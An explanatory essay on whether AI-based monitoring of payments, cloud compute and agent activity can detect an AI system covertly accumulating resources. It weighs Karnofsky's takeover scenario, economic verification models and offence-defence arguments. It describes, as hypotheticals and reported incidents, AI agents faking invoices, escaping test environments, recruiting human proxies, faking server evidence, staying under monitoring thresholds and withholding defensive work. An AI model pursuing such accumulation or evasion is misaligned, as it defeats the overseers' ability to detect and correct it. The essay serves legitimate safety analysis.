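# Whether AI-assisted monitoring keeps pace with the growing volume of AI-driven economic activity

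## What is growing, and who watches it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as buying, paying or running code, with little human direction. Businesses and consumers have begun to give agents budgets and passwords. Banks, card networks and cloud companies use AI to look for fraud and misuse on their systems. Whether this monitoring keeps up with the agents' activity matters both for ordinary crime and for covert accumulation, a worry particular to AI safety. Covert accumulation means an AI system gathering money, computing power or other assets without authorisation while trying not to be noticed.

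In a hypothetical case, an AI agent handles purchasing for a mid-sized manufacturer. It registers a fake supplier, approves a few hundred dollars of its invoices each week, and spends the money on rented AI chips. It runs copies of itself on those chips, and the copies take on paid freelance work and rent more chips. Would anyone notice before the agent and its copies had accumulated too much to undo?

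According to the needle-in-a-haystack argument, growth in legitimate AI activity makes covert accumulation harder to find every year. The usual reply is that the same AI can search for it. Both positions rest on claims about quantities, and those quantities are very unequal.

The manufacturer's agent would leave traces in the company's own systems, the payment system, and the records of whoever rented out the chips. So there are three streams to measure: agents' actions inside companies, payments made by agents, and compute (computing power for AI, counted in chips or hours of chip use).

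### The size of each stream

AI spending is concentrated in compute. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026; figures also reported in Clark, *Import AI 459*) puts US spending on AI compute at $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. That is growth of more than 140% a year. Physical capacity grew faster, roughly tripling each year, because newer chips do more work per dollar.

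Korinek and McKelvey estimate these sums from projections of data-centre electricity use rather than from invoices. They work out how many hours of chip time that power could support, then multiply by the lowest contract rental rate they have for each type of chip. A separate estimate from chip sales roughly agrees, once they allow for its worldwide scope. The series covers all AI compute and doesn't list compute bought by agents separately. Korinek and McKelvey call the split between training (building a model) and inference (running the finished one) "largely unobserved" and assume it is about half and half.

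The best public measure of agents' actions is indirect. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) counts the tools that developers publish for agents using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the dominant open standard for connecting agents to outside software. The number of tools rose from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026. Monthly downloads of MCP servers, the small programs that package these tools, rose from 80,000 to 14 million. Some of this growth reflects the spread of MCP itself, which was two months old in January 2025.

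Tools that let an agent alter something (edit a file, send an email, move money), rather than read or analyse, also grew as a share of downloads, from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The number of servers that can execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Most of the activity is still programming, though, since software and IT tools account for 90% of server downloads.

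Download counts also show only that a tool was installed, and an installed tool might run a million times or never. Stein could match download figures to only 3,854 of 19,388 servers, and the data exclude tools that companies build privately. The count is better evidence of growth in what agents can do than of how much they do.

Agents account for a very small share of payments so far. Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year, and its chief executive told investors in October that agent commerce remains "very small" beside the rest of the business, as Hobart-Williams (2026) reported in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*. Visa did not say how many transactions involved agents. Mastercard has cited an estimate that agents mediate 0.4% of e-commerce transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value. On its third-quarter call, Mastercard said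 agent volumes were rising every week but were not yet significant, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* (2026).

Over the Black Friday weekend of 2026, AI agents bought about $20 million of goods for their owners through Link, the digital wallet of the payments company Stripe, according to the New York Times' *Who Used A.I. Agents to Shop Over Black Friday?* (2026). ENTER.CO's *Compras con agentes de IA* (2026) reports that Stripe processed $40 billion in total over the same days of 2025. The agents' purchases equal about one dollar in 2,000 of that total.

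Some measures of buying through AI agents have grown very quickly. Forter, a fraud-prevention company, saw 115 times as many agent orders over the Thanksgiving weekend as a year earlier, according to Coin-Turk's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı*. Daily spending through Link's agent wallet rose nearly 80-fold between early September and mid-November, according to Stripe data reported by Inc. Russia (2026). But the wallet was new in September, so even a small increase in spending would produce a high growth rate. The same article reports that only about 500 of Uber's roughly 320 million trips and orders in the last week of October came through agents.

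One area where AI agents already make payments in large numbers is x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web resource while requesting it, usually with stablecoins (crypto tokens pegged to the dollar). The payments are recorded on public ledgers, so outsiders can count them. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives a count made with the data firm Artemis, and *Who's actually paying?*, from the blockchain investigation firm TRM Labs, gives another. Coin-Turk reports a wider figure from Allium for agent payments on blockchains.

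| Who counted | Period | Payments | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa and Artemis | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
| TRM Labs | since May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |
| Allium, in Coin-Turk | third quarter of 2026 | 68.3 million | $3.7 million | 5 cents |

The rows differ in dates, coverage and which payments they exclude. Visa and Artemis remove tests and wash trades, in which people pay themselves to make a system look busy. Visa's summary gives the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but its totals work out to 14 cents. Chainalysis, another blockchain analysis firm, found more than 138 million x402 payments on the Base network alone, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. Over 87% of the payments it examined were for ten cents or less, according to wallstreet-online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen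 ab*.

The number of records is growing rapidly while the money in them stays small, which affects how much cover the growth provides. A stolen million dollars would equal more than a quarter of everything in Allium's third-quarter count, but only about five parts in a million of US compute spending in 2025. Real monitors don't compare anyone with a national total, and a cloud provider is more likely to compare a customer with that customer's own past. Still, the totals differ so much that fast growth in AI activity means something different in each stream.

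The agent share of payments is probably also an undercount. Some agents type the owner's card details into the checkout form, and the merchant may never learn that an agent was there (Currency Research, *Pioneering Agentic Payments Technology to Power Commerce in the Age of AI*, 2025). An AI system trying to avoid notice would have good reason to do the same. Monitors would then have to look for it among all of Visa's 281 billion transactions, not just the 0.4% attributed to agents.

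### Who can see what

Banks and card networks see the amount, time, payer and payee of each payment, and merchants' fraud systems add details about the shopper's device and behaviour. In TechCentral's *Mastercard bets billions on the tech that could eat its lunch*, Mastercard says its fraud systems analyse more than a trillion data points in real time.

Merchants lose some of the data they use to detect fraud when an AI agent does the shopping. Riskified, which sells fraud prevention and so has an interest in the result, tested the checkout inside ChatGPT and found that 34% of the data its fraud models normally use was missing. The Paypers' *Riskified report key takeaways* says that orders went through that a competent system should have declined. Mastercard's remedy is Agent Pay, which checks that the buyer authorised the agent and makes both the merchant and the card issuer aware of it.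 On public ledgers, anyone can read every payment, but the ledger lists wallets and not the people or programs behind them.

Cloud providers know who holds an account, which chips the customer rented and for how long, and how the customer paid. They can also measure power draw and network traffic. They don't ordinarily look at what a customer runs, so the manufacturer's agent would look to them like a small new client who pays on time.

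AI developers can see the most, at least for models that run on their own servers, because the instructions, the model's output and its requests to use tools all pass through their systems. They can't see what happens when somebody downloads an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public) and runs it on other machines. The company that uses the agent has its own logs and approval rules. In one survey that Stein cites, 68% of those deploying agents typically let them take no more than ten steps before a person intervened.

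Regulators have the least direct view. They can demand records from the firms they supervise, but they mostly depend on what those firms collected. Stein's tool count, which grew out of a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England, lists agents' share of all transactions as something future monitoring could track, so a fairly basic number is still missing. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) treats the visibility of agents to supervisors as one of the variables that determine how much risk agents pose to the financial system. The paper is a conceptual framework and does not measure how visible agents are now.

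None of these watchers sees the whole chain. In the invented case, the bank sees a routine transfer to a registered business, and the cloud provider sees a new customer. The developer might see the incriminating part if the copies still run on its servers and someone checks.

### From record to response

Monitoring follows much the same steps in all these places. Somebody collects records, and a monitor, usually software, compares them with a baseline of normal activity. If the difference is big enough, the monitor raises an alert, which flags the case for further examination. An investigator then works out what happened, and someone acts by declining a payment, freezing an account, shutting down the rented machines or cancelling the agent's passwords.

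A failure at any step can spoil the rest. The missing checkout data in Riskified's test is a failure of collection, and later steps can't fully make up for it, however well they are done.

Baselines have a different weakness: they go out of date. In late 2025, the median time between a crypto wallet first receiving money and making its first x402 payment was 73 days. By the third quarter of 2026, it was 18 minutes, according to the Chainalysis figures in wallstreet-online. A monitor using last year's baseline would flag a wallet that spends within 20 minutes of its first funding as very unusual, even though half of new wallets now do this. Updating the baseline removes these false alarms, but a wallet that an AI system has just opened for its own purposes then no longer stands out on that measure.

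There is a trade-off between catching fraud and avoiding false alarms. The false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate activity that a monitor wrongly flags. If the manufacturer's bank flags every payment to a supplier less than three months old, it will catch the fake supplier, but it will also flag every honest new supplier its customers take on. A rule that flags fewer payments spares the honest suppliers but may miss the fake one. Even a very low false-alarm rate produces many alerts across billions of transactions, and each alert takes an investigator's time.

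The last step depends on what can still be undone. A bank can reverse many card payments weeks later. But Visa concedes there is no settled way to reverse a payment that went wrong when agents pay other agents in long chains, thousands of times an hour.

### What counts as keeping pace

Keeping pace can mean three things. The first is that every payment, login and chip rental gets at least an automated check. The second is that the cases worth worrying about trigger alerts and don't get missed among the other alerts. The third is that monitors stop harmful activity before the money is out of reach or the copies are running somewhere else.

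A monitor can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. Software may read and score every one of the manufacturer's payments but fail to find the suspicious ones because it rates them all normal. Or the bank may flag the paper supplier in week two but leave the alert in a queue until week nine, by which time the agent has moved its copies to a second provider.

It also works the other way round, since a monitor that reads very little can sometimes cover most of the risk. About 4,000 wallets account for some 90% of x402 spending after Visa and Artemis remove the noise, according to The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M*. A team that examined those wallets closely and ignored the rest would be looking at nearly all the money. (It would miss an AI system that spread its funds over thousands of small wallets, so this works better against the careless than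 the careful.)

Companies tend to publish the first kind of figure, like Mastercard's trillion data points, because they can count what their systems process. The second kind is much harder to obtain, because calculating the share of covert accumulation that a monitor finds requires knowing how much it missed, and the missed cases are not among its alerts.

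## The case that legitimate AI activity will hide an accumulating AI

According to the needle-in-a-haystack argument, those missed cases will become more common. The argument has three premises.

1. Volume: legitimate AI activity becomes vast and varied.
2. Resemblance: an AI that gathers resources without authorisation can do so through the same actions as legitimate AI systems, such as earning, paying and renting servers.
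3. Attention: people and institutions can look into only so many anomalies.

If all three premises hold, the accumulating AI goes unnoticed among other AIs, or somebody finds it too late to undo what it has done. The two fullest versions of the argument rely on different premises. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 version relies mostly on the premise about resemblance, while a 2026 economic model relies almost entirely on the one about attention.

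### Karnofsky's hidden headquarters

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky considers what would happen if AI systems turned against people, leaving aside why they would. He imagines systems that are no smarter than skilled humans but very numerous. Using the framework of a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The hardware that trained the system could then run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to roughly 6% of the world's working-age population. Those copies could earn money, rent more hardware and run more copies.

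The AIs don't have to sneak into the economy, because people put them there. Companies deploy them wherever it pays, in research, trading and high-level decisions, and perhaps in vehicles, robots and weapons. Most of the time the AIs behave well, since that is how their numbers and influence grow. A few get caught stealing or exploiting security holes, and the world carries on using AI. (The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026 was a bit like this. As Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* recounts, agents broke out of an OpenAI test environment and got into another company's network without any human's knowledge, though they kept running on OpenAI's own machines.)

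Most of the AIs' servers are in a few places, which people could shut down if the AIs' intentions became obvious. So the AIs need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", property where they can operate safe from shutdown. He describes several ways to get one, two of which are directly relevant to monitoring.

In one scenario, the AIs recruit human allies through deception, blackmail or sincere promises of good treatment later. They give the allies valuable inventions or instructions for making money, and the allies rent servers and buy property in their own names. Because humans officially own the AIs' headquarters, the authorities could find it very hard to detect.

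The other way doesn't require any new property. AIs working for a company find holes in its security and use them to fake the evidence of what they are doing. The managers see a server farm full of AIs working on profitable projects, while the AIs are actually using the servers as their headquarters or sending money to outside bank accounts to set one up elsewhere.

Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough. He compares the situation to revolutions and civil wars, in which people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together. He thinks the full scale of the threat could stay ambiguous even after outsiders notice that AIs at a headquarters are seeking autonomy and accumulating resources. This part of his case is about a slow or hesitant response, which better detection would only partly fix.

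Karnofsky calls this "necessarily speculative". *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a forum post that works through his argument, questions how useful so many AIs would be at first, since a manager who suddenly received a million new staff would need job descriptions and a hierarchy before putting them to work. But it finds the takeover plausible without hundreds of millions of AIs, and it points out that a headquarters needn't be a single site. In a commodities group, the AIs could spread their planning across the trading, mining, refining and transport operations, which would make the planning very hard for people to notice.

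The argument depends surprisingly little on the volume of legitimate AI activity. Karnofsky considers a world in which people restrict human-level AI to a tiny share of computing power, and he thinks it is in many ways more dangerous, because an escaped AI would have little competition for server space. It could hack some servers, recruit a few allies and start making money, and to an outsider it might look like a group of people renting servers for quantitative finance. With little legitimate AI activity around it, the AI would hide among ordinary human businesses, which are already numerous enough to conceal it.

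### The economic version

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, start from the cost of checking work. They line up all the tasks in the economy from the easiest to automate to the hardest, and in the simplest form of their model each task has two costs:

- cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ compute
- cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience

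The feedback delay is the time it takes to learn how something turned out. It might be milliseconds for a programming error and years for a venture capital investment. Experience makes the delay matter less because an expert can often judge the outcome without waiting.

Agents take over a task when automating it costs less than the human wage. People can afford to check a task when checking it costs less than the verification budget, the most that anyone will pay for checking. The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that agents can affordably do minus the share that people can affordably check. The "verifiable share" is the share of tasks that meet both conditions. Catalini and colleagues use the term "Runaway Risk Zone" for tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check.

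If compute grows, the cost to automate each task falls and the agents' share rises towards 100%. Nothing in the second formula changes, so the share that people can check stays the same and the gap widens.

The measurability gap can widen without changing the share of agents' work that goes unchecked. Suppose agents can affordably do 40% of tasks, people can affordably check 50%, and tasks that are hard to automate are no harder to check than the rest. Agents then do 20% of all tasks with checking and 20% without. If compute grows until agents can do every task, but people can still check only 50%, agents do the other 50% unchecked. The gap has grown from minus 10 to plus 50 percentage points, and unchecked work has grown from 20% to 50% of all tasks, but it is still half of what agents do.

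For the unchecked fraction to rise too, either checking has to get harder or agents have to move on to tasks that are harder to check. Catalini and colleagues expect checking to get harder because human experience will decline. Junior staff become experts by doing routine work, which agents are taking over. Catalini and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The remaining experts also speed up their own replacement, because their corrections become training data for the next agents.

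If wages, budgets and feedback delays are held fixed, the widening gap follows from the assumption that compute appears in the formula for automating but not in the formula for verifying. The question is whether checking really depends on human time, and Catalini and colleagues leave some room for doubt. One of their remedies is better "observability", meaning tools that turn an agent's behaviour into signals an expert can read quickly. Such tools shorten the feedback delay, and because they are software, more compute could plausibly make checking cheaper too.

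The model also applies beyond covert accumulation, to any agent's work that looks fine but isn't, such as code that passes its tests but contains a hidden vulnerability, or a fund that earns steady returns by taking on risks nobody sees. These problems can take years to surface. By contrast, somebody could find out whether the manufacturer's new supplier exists by visiting its address, which is an easy check by the model's own measure. The purchasing agent is safe from detection because nobody has a particular reason to visit this supplier rather than any other.

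In Catalini and colleagues' core model, adding more agents doesn't make any given task harder to check, so the model leaves out the needle-in-a-haystack argument. They come closer to it in a later extension, where they say that checking can't grow in line with the number of agents and that firms will have to sample the work and decide which cases deserve an expert.

### Why firms would deploy agents they can't check

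Catalini and colleagues expect firms to deploy AI agents whose work they can't afford to verify, rather than hold them back, because firms keep the savings while other people bear much of the harm. In their model, a firm sets its verification budget by weighing the cost of checking against its liability for unchecked work that goes wrong. If that liability is close to zero, the budget falls to the minimum.

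Competition makes this worse. Buyers often can't tell checked work from unchecked work, so the cheaper unchecked work crowds out checked work. A firm that develops better checks also pays the whole cost, while its rivals share the benefit. Catalini told MIT Sloan that calls to restrict AI to assisting human workers are unlikely to hold under this pressure. He would rather firms build verification into how they use AI.

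The purchasing agent fits this account. It costs the manufacturer a few hundred dollars a week, probably less than paying someone to look for it would. If the copies on rented chips eventually do serious damage, most of it will fall on other people. So from its own point of view, the manufacturer is sensible not to look very hard.

But the same equations also support the opposing case. As long as a firm faces any liability, its optimal verification budget rises with the number of agents it deploys. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to keep paying for expert checks where failure is expensive for the firm itself, as in healthcare, defence and financial services. To spend ordinary money, an accumulating AI has to move it through financial services.

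### How much weight each premise bears

It is easier to argue now than in 2022 that an accumulating AI would resemble legitimate ones. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI could support itself using existing services. It would take freelance work or trade, receive payment in a crypto wallet that needs no verified identity, and buy access to models and cloud servers from providers that accept crypto. It could sustain itself once its expected income covered its running costs. The evidence that agents could earn enough was weak when the paper was written in April. It cites a 2025 benchmark on which agents completed only 2.5% of realistic freelance projects, though agents have improved a great deal since then.

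An AI that earns money this way has little to disguise. The work is real and the customers are satisfied, so there is no victim to complain. Hyperdimensional predicts that some self-funding agents will be lawful and useful, while others will turn to crime because it pays better. If so, the fact that an AI funds itself won't show that it is dangerous. Volume does matter here, but indirectly. While self-funding agents are rare, a monitor has reason to look at any of them, but once there are many, it needs some other reason to single one out.

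An accumulating AI can disguise its business, but it still has to run somewhere. A highly capable agent needs a highly capable model, and a small number of cloud companies run most of those. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists about how to detect AI systems outside human control. They conclude that network traffic to these companies is the most reliable structural sign now available, and that unusual bills and purchases of compute could add to it. But legitimate agents send the same kind of traffic, so the sign narrows the search without identifying the AI. An AI that ran an open-weight model on its own hardware wouldn't send that traffic at all. Bollinger and colleagues also had no confirmed case of lost control on which to test their methods.

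People can become less attentive to AI activity even when its volume doesn't grow. Bollinger and colleagues found that as agents prove useful, the people in charge review their work less critically, lose track of what they have done, and let them make decisions that nobody meant to delegate. The manufacturer's staff might check every invoice in the agent's first month and almost none by its twelfth, even if the number of invoices stayed the same.

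Catalini and colleagues consider a case in which checking doesn't depend on human time. If AI can verify AI, the cost to verify is the smaller of the original human cost and a constant divided by compute. As compute grows, the second amount falls towards zero, so every task becomes affordable to check and the gap appears to close. They call this a false-confidence trap, because an AI checker with the same architecture and training as the agent tends to miss the same errors. In their model, a "correlation penalty" makes agents drift away from human intentions much faster when AI does the checking.

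The penalty can't do this alone, because drift in the model is proportional to the penalty times the gap. If AI checking closed the gap, drift would be zero however large the penalty. The trap works only if the gap appears to close while errors that AI checkers miss keep it open. Catalini and colleagues assume that the penalty is large and don't estimate it. Their version of the argument therefore holds up under cheap AI checking only if AI monitors share blind spots with the agents they watch, which experiments would have to test.

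Karnofsky's version of the argument holds up better. AI checkers that were cheap, tireless and independent of the systems they watched could investigate every new supplier and cloud customer, and they would probably catch the manufacturer's fake supplier within days. A real company with a real human owner, renting servers on an AI's behalf, would be much harder to catch, because the evidence would be in the owner's private messages and on rented machines that the cloud provider doesn't ordinarily inspect. More checkers wouldn't help much without access to that evidence.

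Monitors would also need somebody to act on what they found. According to Qu and colleagues, to persist, a self-copying AI has to start new copies faster than others can take them down. If it starts three a week and the cloud providers shut down two, it keeps growing, even if the monitors have found every copy.

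## The case that monitoring grows with the activity it watches

An AI that has escaped its owners starts with only the computing power it can rent or steal, while the companies and governments looking for it have nearly all the rest. The reply to the needle-in-a-haystack argument starts from this difference. Growth in AI produces more legitimate activity to hide in, but it also produces cheaper and better monitors, and the people who want to find a hidden AI own most of them.

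### Cheaper agents, cheaper monitors

An AI monitor that reads payment records or agents' logs runs on the same kind of model as the agents, so an advance that makes agents cheaper should make monitors cheaper too. If an agent's action costs one cent of compute and a monitor can read the record of it for a tenth of a cent, checking every action adds 10% to the cost. If both costs then fall tenfold and agents do ten times as much, the total cost stays the same, and checking still adds 10%. The saving applies only to reading records, not to the work of human investigators who follow up alerts.

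Cost may also limit which model does the monitoring. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report on cyber conflict from the think tank CNAS, says AI has traditionally helped defenders by scaling up their work and responding to attacks in real time. But it lists the growing cost of running the most capable models among the developments that could now favour attackers. A monitor has to read everything, so its owner will probably choose a cheap model, while the hidden AI can reason at length about the one invoice it needs to get past that model.

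### Who has more AI

Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US spending on AI compute was $219 billion in 2025. If the companies behind that spending put 1% of it into monitoring, their monitoring budget would be about $2.2 billion a year, about 220 times the budget of a hidden AI that spent $10 million. The monitoring budget would grow as the industry did.

An escaped AI in hiding would have trouble catching up. The chips that run the most capable models are expensive and come from few sellers, so governments and chip makers could probably shut escaped AIs out of most of the supply. Those AIs would then fall further behind as their chips aged and sellers took more care over new ones. Shutting them out completely would be much harder. An escaped AI could hire people to buy chips or set up fake start-ups to rent them, and it could split into hundreds of small groups so that the discovery of one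 didn't lead to the others. The limited supply of chips is therefore a better reason to expect hidden AIs to stay small than to expect monitors to find them all.

*My response to AI 2027* (2025), by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, applies similar reasoning to a much more extreme case. It responds to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one ending, a misaligned AI (one whose goals aren't what its makers intended) kills almost everyone in 2030. Buterin objects that the leading AI's powers grow enormously in this story while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies in factories by 2030, the second-strongest can at least install air filters and virus sensors in buildings. A person facing a superhumanly persuasive AI should also have a slightly weaker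 one of their own to analyse what it tells them. He thinks defence is unrealistic only if one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else even partly keeps up.

Buterin only partly supports the case for monitoring, though. He prefers defences that "armor the sheep" to ones that "hunt down all the wolves". At the manufacturer, the first kind would block payment to any new supplier until someone had confirmed that the supplier exists, while the second would search the invoices after they were paid. Buterin thinks universal surveillance would need a single dominant power to run it, and that a powerful AI could take over such a system and use it to attack.

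Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that armour is better where feasible, but points out that it often isn't. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they can't make everyone impossible to kill. Countering covert accumulation seems to require both armour and detection. A supplier check would stop the fake invoices but not an AI that earns its money from satisfied customers.

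The more serious disagreement is about the assumption behind the 220-to-one ratio that the legitimate AIs, including the monitors, do what their owners want. In the same thread, Abram Demski replies that in the scenario all the defensive technology would come from AI, and the best AIs would belong to one coalition. Those AIs could fail to produce the technology that would stop them, or produce a poor version of it.

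Tom Davidson suggests a test in which the company asks its AI for the 50 most promising defences and separately asks human experts for theirs. If the experts come up with an excellent idea that the AI left out, that is some evidence that the AI is holding back. Kokotajlo doubts that the test would settle anything, because staff couldn't tell an evil AI from one with somewhat different priorities, and too few of them would agree to act.

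Financial monitoring allows a cleaner version of Davidson's test. A bank can plant a thousand fake invoices among the real ones and count how many its AI monitor flags. Nobody has to argue about what a good answer would look like, since the bank wrote the fakes. (A disloyal monitor could still pass by recognising the planted invoices, so they would have to look like the ones that criminals or other AIs actually produce.)

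### The needle has to grow

If the manufacturer's agent takes $300 a week, it has $15,600 after a year, which is less than the roughly $17,500 it costs to run a single AI chip all year at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. To pay for $1 million of compute a year, the agent and its copies would have to rob 64 manufacturers in the same way, take more from each, or earn the money through paid work. Each of these options creates more records and gives more people a chance to notice something.

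Growth also gives monitors more than one chance to detect a hoard. A hoard that doubled every month would be about 4,000 times as large after a year. A monitor that missed it in January could catch it in February, when it would be twice as large, as long as the AI hadn't yet done anything irreversible.

But total spending grows as well. US spending on AI compute multiplied by about 2.4 in each of the last two years, so a hoard that doubled each year would become a smaller share of the total. Monitors that compare each customer with its own past would still detect the growth. How much the AI needs also depends on what it wants the resources for. It would have to keep up with the leading AI companies' growth to compete with them, but it might need only a small sum to carry out one destructive cyberattack, and that sum could fall as models got cheaper.

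The forum post *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* adds that hiding gets in the way of growth. An escaped AI has to stay hidden, improve itself and gather resources, but training a better version of itself takes a lot of compute, which makes it easier to detect. If it doesn't improve, it has no advantage over other AIs. It can alternate between quiet and busy periods, but this takes time, and it is competing with AI projects that don't have to hide.

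A commenter on the post objected that secret training runs aren't difficult, since outsiders know nothing about the runs at Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and other small AI companies. The reply was that their data centres presumably know who their customers are. Both points seem right. A training run can be invisible to the public and still obvious to whoever supplies the electricity and chips, so whether a company can train in secret depends on what its suppliers check.

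An AI can avoid the conflict by staying where it is, pretending to share its owner's aims, and helping the owner gain power. *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* describes this as the more dangerous route. The AI then has access to a large company's compute and a legitimate reason to train on it. Growth doesn't expose an AI like this, because the owner wants it to grow. The argument from the growing needle is therefore strongest against an escaped AI and has little bearing on one that its owners trust, like the AIs in Karnofsky's story that fake the evidence of what a server farm is doing.

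### Why equal growth can help attackers first

Even if monitors and hidden AIs improve at the same rate, the balance between them can change, for reasons Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) explain in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*

They write the attacker's expected success as F(A, D), where A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's. Some earlier definitions of the offence-defence balance assumed a constant ratio, so that if an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender's $1 million, it needs $6 million to beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe let the ratio change with the amounts. One of their two measures is:

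- ratio for success = D ÷ the smallest A that gives the attacker a chosen level of success

A higher value means an easier attack. The value in the example is one third. If the defender doubles its spending to $2 million and the attacker now needs $10 million, the value falls to one fifth, so the growth in spending has helped the defender. For their other measure, Garfinkel and Dafoe fix the ratio between the two budgets and track how well the attacker does as both budgets grow.

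If a country walls off half its border, an invader can go around the end. Walling the whole border costs about twice as much but is worth far more than twice as much. France didn't extend the Maginot Line, its chain of forts facing Germany, along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the German invasion of 1940 exploited the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that France might have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

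Software flaws follow a similar pattern. In a toy example, an attacker and a defender with equal budgets search independently for a program's 100 flaws, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws it has found and the defender has missed. If each side finds a share p of the flaws, the attacker has on average 100 × p × (1 − p) to use.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws, on average | Chance of at least one |
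|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | over 99% |
| 50% | 25 | over 99% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

While each side finds less than 50% of the flaws, more searching by both helps the attacker, because the defender hasn't found most of the flaws the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this "gap exploitation." Above 50%, the defender has usually already found the flaws the attacker finds, so more searching helps the defender, which they call "defensive saturation." An article in War on the Rocks explains that the defender eventually finds every flaw, leaving nothing to exploit.

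The last column, however, shows that an attacker who needs only one flaw is almost certain to have one even when both sides find 90% of them. The average number of usable flaws starts to fall once both sides find more than half, but the defender isn't reasonably safe until it has found nearly all of them.

Some conflicts do not turn in the defender's favour. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that defence against drone swarms may meet the conditions for this pattern but that missile defence probably doesn't. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives an example from biology, where defenders with more and better AI could still lose because even a very capable protein-predicting model might not easily find cures for toxins designed with a weaker one.

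Lennart Maschmeyer, a cybersecurity researcher, expects the same sequence in cyber conflict, but for a different reason. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* (2026), he argues that AI is good at detection and poor at deception, so attackers benefit only until defenders adopt it. His main example is the escape of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's network. He writes that Hugging Face's own AI agents helped it detect the intruders almost instantly, though he also counts 17,600 actions by the intruders within four days.

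The incident is decent evidence that AI can catch a noisy intruder, but it doesn't show that AI can catch another AI that submits one plausible invoice a week. AI is also poor at deception now, which could change with the next generation of models.

### What monitoring would need to follow the curve

In monitoring, the border consists of every account, payment channel and rented machine that an AI accumulating resources could use. Monitors can reach saturation only if their coverage grows faster than this border. The number of tools published for agents rose 36-fold in 13 months by Stein's count, and each new kind of tool or payment may need its own checks.

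Scoring every payment is also not enough if the fake supplier gets a normal score. More computing power helps when the records contain evidence that the software was too crude to find. But if payments to the fake supplier look exactly like payments to a real one, somebody needs to get other evidence, such as a photograph of the premises.

Monitoring has to be repeated, whereas a software flaw can be fixed once. A bank that checks a supplier's invoices in March has to check them again in April. This makes coverage more expensive, but it also means that the AI has to get past the monitor repeatedly. If each weekly check had a 2% chance of catching the manufacturer's agent, independently of the others, the agent would have only about a 35% chance of going a year without being caught. The repetition doesn't help if the monitor makes the same mistake every week.

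Gaps in monitoring are also less useful to an AI accumulating resources than gaps in a defensive line are to an invading army. An army needs only one gap to get through, but an AI can accumulate only as much as the gaps can hold. If 99% of cloud capacity were well monitored, the AI would have to fit within the remaining 1% and share it with criminals who were also avoiding monitoring. Incomplete monitoring could therefore limit how much AIs accumulate long before it could stop them from accumulating anything.

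### Watching a market of agents

The most detailed proposal for using AI to watch AI commerce comes from Google DeepMind. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers the possibility that human-level general intelligence will first emerge from many specialised agents that delegate work to one another and trade. No single agent would have to be especially capable, so testing agents one at a time could miss that intelligence. The paper proposes having the agents trade inside a controlled market, with gates between it and the open internet or the real financial system.

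In the system Tomašev and colleagues describe, monitoring software would continuously track transactions, flows of information and who was using how much compute, looking for signs of collusion and for groups of agents gaining too much power. It would also map which agents work together, in case a stable cluster was turning into an "intelligence core". They expect agents to interact far too often for people to follow, so AI would do much of the monitoring. They suggest that weaker AIs might be able to oversee stronger ones but say this needs more research.

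The market would also have circuit breakers, automatic rules that slow or stop trading. A sudden rise in transactions, or one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, could trigger them. The response would begin with higher fees or limits on the agents concerned and could extend to pausing all non-essential activity. Human overseers would have authority to step in, although the paper warns that a capable system might overwhelm or manipulate them.

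Tomašev and colleagues see a weakness in fixed rules. Advanced agents would probably learn the thresholds and stay just below them, for example by spacing out a burst of transactions to avoid tripping a circuit breaker. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people start aiming at it. They propose keeping the criteria hidden and changing them, as financial auditors do.

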